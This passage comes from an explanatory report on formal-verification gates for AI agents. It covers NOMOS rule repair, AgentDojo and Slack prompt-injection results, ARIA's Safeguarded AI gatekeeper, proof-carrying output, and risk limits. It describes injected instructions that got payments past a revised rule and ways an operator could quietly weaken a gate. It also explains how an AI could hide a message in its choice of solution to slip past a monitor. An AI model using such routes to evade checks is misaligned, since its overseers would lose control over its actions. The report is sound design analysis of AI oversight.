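The researchers found a fourth wrongly blocked cabin change among the blocks that the reviewer had approved. Their handwritten rules had missed all four because they contained the same misreading of the policy as the compiled rules. In a replay of the conversations without a gate, the handwritten rules had also refused all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules refused.

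The confirmation dispute is about whether the policy lets one "yes" cover several changes. If it does, the airline agent's violation rate without the gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%. The company has to choose a reading, as with the unclear clause in Ryanair's refund policy.

Success rates are also a poor guide to which rules are faulty. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the correct solution to the task. Their baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 blocks, while the gate that stopped changes to the number of passengers was right in all nine of its blocks. Removing the baggage gate from a set of five raised the success rate by 3 points, and removing the passenger gate instead raised it by 4. Differences that small may be noise, but an operator who kept only the rules that improved success would have dropped both the faulty rule and the correct one.

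### Repairing a rule without weakening it

An operator can test a proposed change by looking at the calls it would release. Let D be the set of calls that the old rules block and the new rules allow. If the written policy permits every call in D, the change is a repair. If D contains a call that the policy forbids, the change weakens the specification. The disputed rules come out as follows:

| Rule | Calls that users or agents need released | Written policy |
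|---|---|---|
| Authentication before any tool | The two customer lookups | Requires them |
| No payment request while a bill is overdue | Requests for overdue bills | Permits them |
| No changes in basic economy | Cabin changes that keep the same flights | Permits them |
| One confirmation per change | Further changes after a single "yes" | Unclear |
| Payments only to known accounts | Payments to an account found only in a bill | Forbids them |

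The first three rules can be repaired. The fourth needs a decision about what the policy means. Loosening the fifth would weaken the specification, regardless of how many customers asked for it.

A change to a rule can also allow more than it needs to. If the airline deleted its basic economy rule, customers could change cabin, but they could also change their flights, which the policy forbids. Narrowing the rule to cover only flight changes would fix this. In the telecoms case, the operator could stop applying the faulty rule to payment requests. This would end the complaints and allow nothing new that the policy forbids, but the clause would remain unenforced because the agent could still send a payment request for a bill that wasn't overdue.

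For a simple edit, such as removing two tools from a list, an operator can work out D by reading the rules. For a change to the program behind a condition, the operator can replay past calls against both versions and inspect every call whose verdict changes. The log should record the old rule, the new rule, the policy clause and the reason, as NOMOS does for its automatic repairs. NOMOS also repeats most of its checks when someone loads an edited rule file, but these checks detect rules that cannot work, so the file would still load normally if someone had deleted an inconvenient rule.

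Replay is also limited because it covers only calls that agents have already attempted, and because a live agent would depart from the recording after a block. As with the tests for Amazon's policy refinements, the past cases therefore need to include calls that must stay blocked, such as attacks.

The comparison also fails if the operator changes the policy along with the rule. Yu and colleagues did this for AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their first policy required the customer to confirm each change in a separate message, which blocked harmless tasks because AgentDojo's users send only one message. They rewrote the clause to require only that the customer's own messages ask for the change. To avoid tailoring the policy to the attacks, they consulted only runs without attacks. A company responding to complaints would have much the same one-sided evidence.

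The program behind the new condition counts a payment as requested if the recipient already appears in the account's history. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent followed a hidden instruction to pay someone in the history, and the gate allowed it. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the simulated payments totaled $41,250. The original rule would presumably have blocked these payments, since no customer had confirmed them. Anyone who checked only whether the new policy allowed the payee would find nothing wrong. Yu and colleagues published both versions of the policy with a note on the revision, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

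Complaints also reveal only the faults that block people. In Slack, one prohibition checked an input called `recipient`, but several of the tools it guarded had no such input, so it never blocked calls to those tools. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 runs. A check in the compiler found the fault and substituted a broader condition, which stopped all 15 attacks but cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. An operator who repairs only the rules that draw complaints will make the gate steadily more lenient, even if each repair is correct.

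## Proposed proof gatekeepers for general AI systems

NOMOS can check an airline's agent because the agent acts through a few tools and the airline has a written policy. Some researchers want a proof gate around far more capable AI systems that do far more varied work. Before any of such a system's output could affect the world, a program would have to check a proof that the output was safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 colleagues, describes the general framework. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, started a programme to build a version of it.

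### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system or its output meets the specification, according to the world model.

A gate needs a world model when its rules concern the consequences of an action. Suppose an AI system proposes closing a valve in a water network. A gate can enforce a ban on closing that valve just by checking the command, but it needs a model of the pipes, pumps and water demand to enforce a limit on water pressure.

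The model can be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it covers everything that could really happen and some things that could not, so it doesn't have to predict the exact pressure. If the pressure stays within the limit in every case the model allows, it will also do so in reality. The eBPF verifier's ranges work the same way and share the drawback that a cruder model makes the gate reject more safe outputs.

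If the model leaves out something that can happen, the gate may release a harmful output with a valid certificate. The paper gives a simple way to account for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the plan has 100 steps, this is about 99%, so the plan could still fail about 1% of the time despite its proof. The paper therefore suggests monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trusted backup if observations contradict the model.

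The framework allows gates of very different strengths. It ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where people can read the proof themselves. The paper classes only levels 8 to 10 as strong, but its definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows asymptotic guarantees, which ensure only that an estimate will approach the right answer as computing time grows.

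A level 4 specification is written in logic but relies on a neural network to recognise concepts that are hard to define, such as whether an action injures someone. That network is a learned classifier, and if the operator changed its threshold, every certificate would still pass verification.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (ARIA, 2024) describes a plan to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted to safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

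Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, describes one possible design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). It combines an advanced AI controller with a simpler, more cautious one. On an electricity grid it might work like this:

1. The advanced controller proposes its next actions.
2. The gate checks whether the cautious controller could still return the grid to a safe state after those actions.
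3. If it could, the advanced controller continues, and the gate repeats the check for the following steps.
4. If it could not, the cautious controller takes over before the grid reaches a point from which it cannot recover.

A false rejection then makes the grid less efficient for a while but doesn't cut anyone's power. Anthropic similarly reroutes blocked questions to a weaker model. The design depends on a cautious controller that already does the job acceptably, which may not exist for a task such as inventing a drug.

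ARIA divided the work into tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. In November 2025 it cancelled the machine learning part, for which it had budgeted £18 million, and put the money into the tools. Dalrymple, the director at the time, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought most of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would probably have selected no team.

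The agency then dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI much less risky than a general chat service. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page explains that rapid progress had disproved the assumption that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Projects from the first round continued, including one on supply chains for medicines.

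ARIA had also hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. When Ammann set out the revised programme in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, she considered timely agreement less likely. The programme now funds open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs. ARIA's call for proposals that month, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), covered cybersecurity, and ARIA has since begun accepting applications on a rolling basis. It wants teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will then attack that software. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

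Proving a firewall secure is quite different from checking whatever a general AI system produces. Developers can finish the firewall's proof before anyone uses it, as SPARK engineers do, so nobody has to wait for each output to be checked.

None of these accounts reports a deployed gatekeeper, so the design has no history of false rejections or complaints. ARIA's reasons for changing course suggest a pressure other than users finding a gate too strict, since customers have little reason to accept a gate when they can get an equally capable AI without one.

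### Proof-carrying output

A more recent proposal covers much less. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, describe "proof-carrying output", in which an AI system returns each answer with a proof that it follows a published rule. A named authority publishes the rule, φ, which must be one that a computer can always decide. For signed inputs x and an answer y, the answer complies if

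φ(x, y) = 1.

In a tax case, x might be a signed statement of income, y the tax due, and φ a check of y against the published rates. Whoever relies on the answer must first have an independent program check the proof. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations.

Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the specification, the answer, the proof and the version of the checker on a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The commitment is dated, and its contents stay hidden unless the user reveals them for an audit.

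An auditor could therefore check which version of a rule approved a decision and test the same decision against an older version. Unlike the proved share, this test would expose a weakened specification. But the ledger would not include answers that people used without recording them, so the auditor would also need a separate count of decisions.

The proposal does not cover free-form prose, false inputs or mistakes in the rule. If a taxpayer signs a false statement of income, the system can produce a valid proof of the wrong tax amount.

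### Where the proposals leave room

The proposals differ most in what they would do without a proof:

| | Guaranteed Safe AI | ARIA's original gatekeeper | Proof-carrying output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof found | Use an estimated limit on the risk; if a running system fails re-verification, shut it down or switch to a safe mode | In Ammann's example, a cautious controller takes over | The user should not act on the answer |
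| Who sets the specification | Ideally, society through collective deliberation | The people affected, by a process still under study | A named authority |
| Probability limit | Allowed | Central to the guarantee | None required; the rule gives yes or no |
| Out of scope | Nothing in principle, though open-ended tasks are much harder to specify | Anything outside the chosen application; Ammann considers chatbots a poor fit | Free-form prose, false inputs, mistakes in the rule |

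*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a strict and a lenient way to handle a missing proof. The strict option is to shut down a system that fails re-verification, which preserves the guarantee. The lenient option is to accept an estimate in place of a proof. This means releasing outputs when the verifier returns "unknown", though the estimate provides more information than a plain timeout would.

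The proposals cover who should write the first specification in more detail than who may change it later. Deliberation among everyone affected would be slow, which would protect the specification from hasty changes after complaints but also delay the repair of a faulty rule, such as the one that locked NOMOS's agent out of every tool. An operator losing money during the delay would want a faster procedure, and whoever controlled that procedure would in practice control the specification.

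### A risk limit as a threshold

Nearly all actions in the physical world carry some risk, so these gates often have to prove that harm is unlikely, not impossible. Ammann gives the example of a guarantee that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. Such a specification contains a number that an operator can adjust, much like a refusal classifier's threshold.

Let u(y) be the highest risk that the verifier cannot rule out for output y, and let δ be the limit in the specification. The gate releases y if

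u(y) ≤ δ.

Suppose the limit δ is one in a million. An output has a true risk of one in 10 million, but the verifier can prove only that the risk is at most one in 200,000, so the gate blocks it. A better proof would lower u(y) and allow the gate to release the output without weakening the guarantee. If the operator instead raises δ to one in 100,000, the gate releases this output and every other output whose proven risk is between the old and new limits. The proved share stays at 100%, but the guarantee is ten times weaker.

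Even a strict per-output limit can allow many harmful outputs if the system is busy. A system that releases 3,000 outputs an hour releases about 26 million a year. A limit of one in a million per output would allow up to about 26 harmful outputs a year on average, and a limit of one in 100,000 would allow up to about 263.

An operator can also loosen the gate without changing δ. If the limit applies to each action separately, an action with a risk of five in a million can be split into ten smaller ones, each with a risk of 0.5 in a million, that pass. An engineer who halves a pump's assumed failure rate in the world model may get a blocked plan approved. Ammann also suggests limiting the risk relative to doing nothing, but an operator could then justify riskier actions by making doing nothing look more dangerous.

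A risk limit has an advantage over a classifier's threshold because it means something outside the system. A regulator can argue about whether one harmful output in a million is acceptable, but a harm score of 0.8 means little to anyone who doesn't know the classifier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes this kind of public scrutiny one of its main arguments. Scrutiny could raise or lower the limit, depending on who takes part.

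Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* contains another adjustable number, a cap on the information an AI can convey through its choice of solution. If a task has several correct solutions, a capable AI could hide a message in which one it chooses. Ammann therefore proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only give it or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical tasks have a single solution, so she would also accept the cap. If 1,024 delivery schedules are equally acceptable, choosing one can convey log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. With a five-bit cap, the gate would have to narrow the choice to 32 schedules, and an operator who found this too restrictive could raise the cap.

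### The case for a gatekeeper

Supporters point out that the gate can be much simpler than the AI it guards, because it only has to check proofs. Finding proofs used to require scarce specialists, but the benchmarks on AI-written programs and proofs show that AI systems are taking over that work.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues in a comment on Ammann's reply that proofs will become necessary as well as practical. A very capable AI is likely to find and exploit any weakness in a system, so testing for known weaknesses won't be enough. Only a proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, provided they fall within the proof's model.

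Supporters also expect AI to help with specifications. It could look for cases where two candidate rules give different verdicts, so that people can choose between the rules. Acar and Goldweber's search for the safest translation of a requirement already does something similar for cloud systems.

A fixed proof requirement should also withstand pressure better than a human reviewer, though this point isn't in the proposals. A checker's result doesn't depend on how important the customer is or how close the deadline is. Someone who wants a blocked output released has to find a proof, obtain a waiver or get the specification changed. If there are no waivers and many organisations share the specification, changing it becomes a public matter.

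### The case against

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers verified software on the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software problems account for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

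He considers most serious AI risks too complex to model. He argues that knowing what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one minimal cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The effects of a chatbot's answer might be even harder to model, because anyone could repeat it anywhere, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

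Ammann replies that a gate doesn't need the precision of the full simulation Dickson demands. To rule out a viral infection, one could check whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. If none can, the gate can release the sequence without simulating a body. This is a strong answer, but Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology such proposals need is far beyond current science.

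In the reply, Ammann acknowledges that her test would also block some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. She proposes developing antibodies in advance against each protein that could help a virus enter cells, and refusing to make DNA fragments for which no antibody is possible. A researcher who needed one of those fragments would have much the same complaint as the biologists whom Fable 5's filters blocked.

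Omohundro would avoid modelling biology by having a biosafety board approve a list of safe sequences. The gate would ensure that a DNA synthesis machine made only those. This specification is simple to check, but much useful research involves new sequences, and each would need the board's approval. Researchers would complain to the board, and if the board became more lenient, the gate would enforce the longer list just as reliably.

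In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) argue mathematically that no system can be safe, trusted and fully general at once. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and a general system as one that always matches or exceeds human capability. Under these demanding definitions, a system that fell short of people on a single problem would not count as general, but it could still be extremely useful.

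The central disagreement is over how much useful work a gate could cover. Ammann recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and not for chatbots. One critic replied that supporters limit the approach to such fields when they defend its feasibility, but cite the dangers of AI in general when they argue for its importance. Another asked what share of economically valuable work AI could do if people used it only for tasks with provable solutions, but no one in the discussion gave an estimate.

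Anything that doesn't qualify has to stay blocked or be exempted as a class. Exempting prose, for example, leaves an easy way around the gate. If the gate rejects an AI system's schedule for a power grid, the system could email the same schedule to an engineer, who might carry it out by hand. To prevent this, the operator would have to require a proof for the engineer's action too, or stop the AI from giving advice about the grid.

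### Pressure to weaken the gate

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* observes that an expensive safety measure gives companies "an incentive to disregard it". It proposes that developers reuse specifications and world models, which would make checking each new AI system much cheaper. Ammann's 2026 plan leaves open how to bring verified products into commercial use without weakening their assurances.

Reuse makes proofs less work to produce but doesn't correct a rule that is too strict. If a shared specification blocks a safe gene therapy, every laboratory that uses it will face the same false rejection, and the laboratories can press for a change together. They may be right, and one correction would then help them all, but loosening the rule by mistake would affect just as many laboratories.
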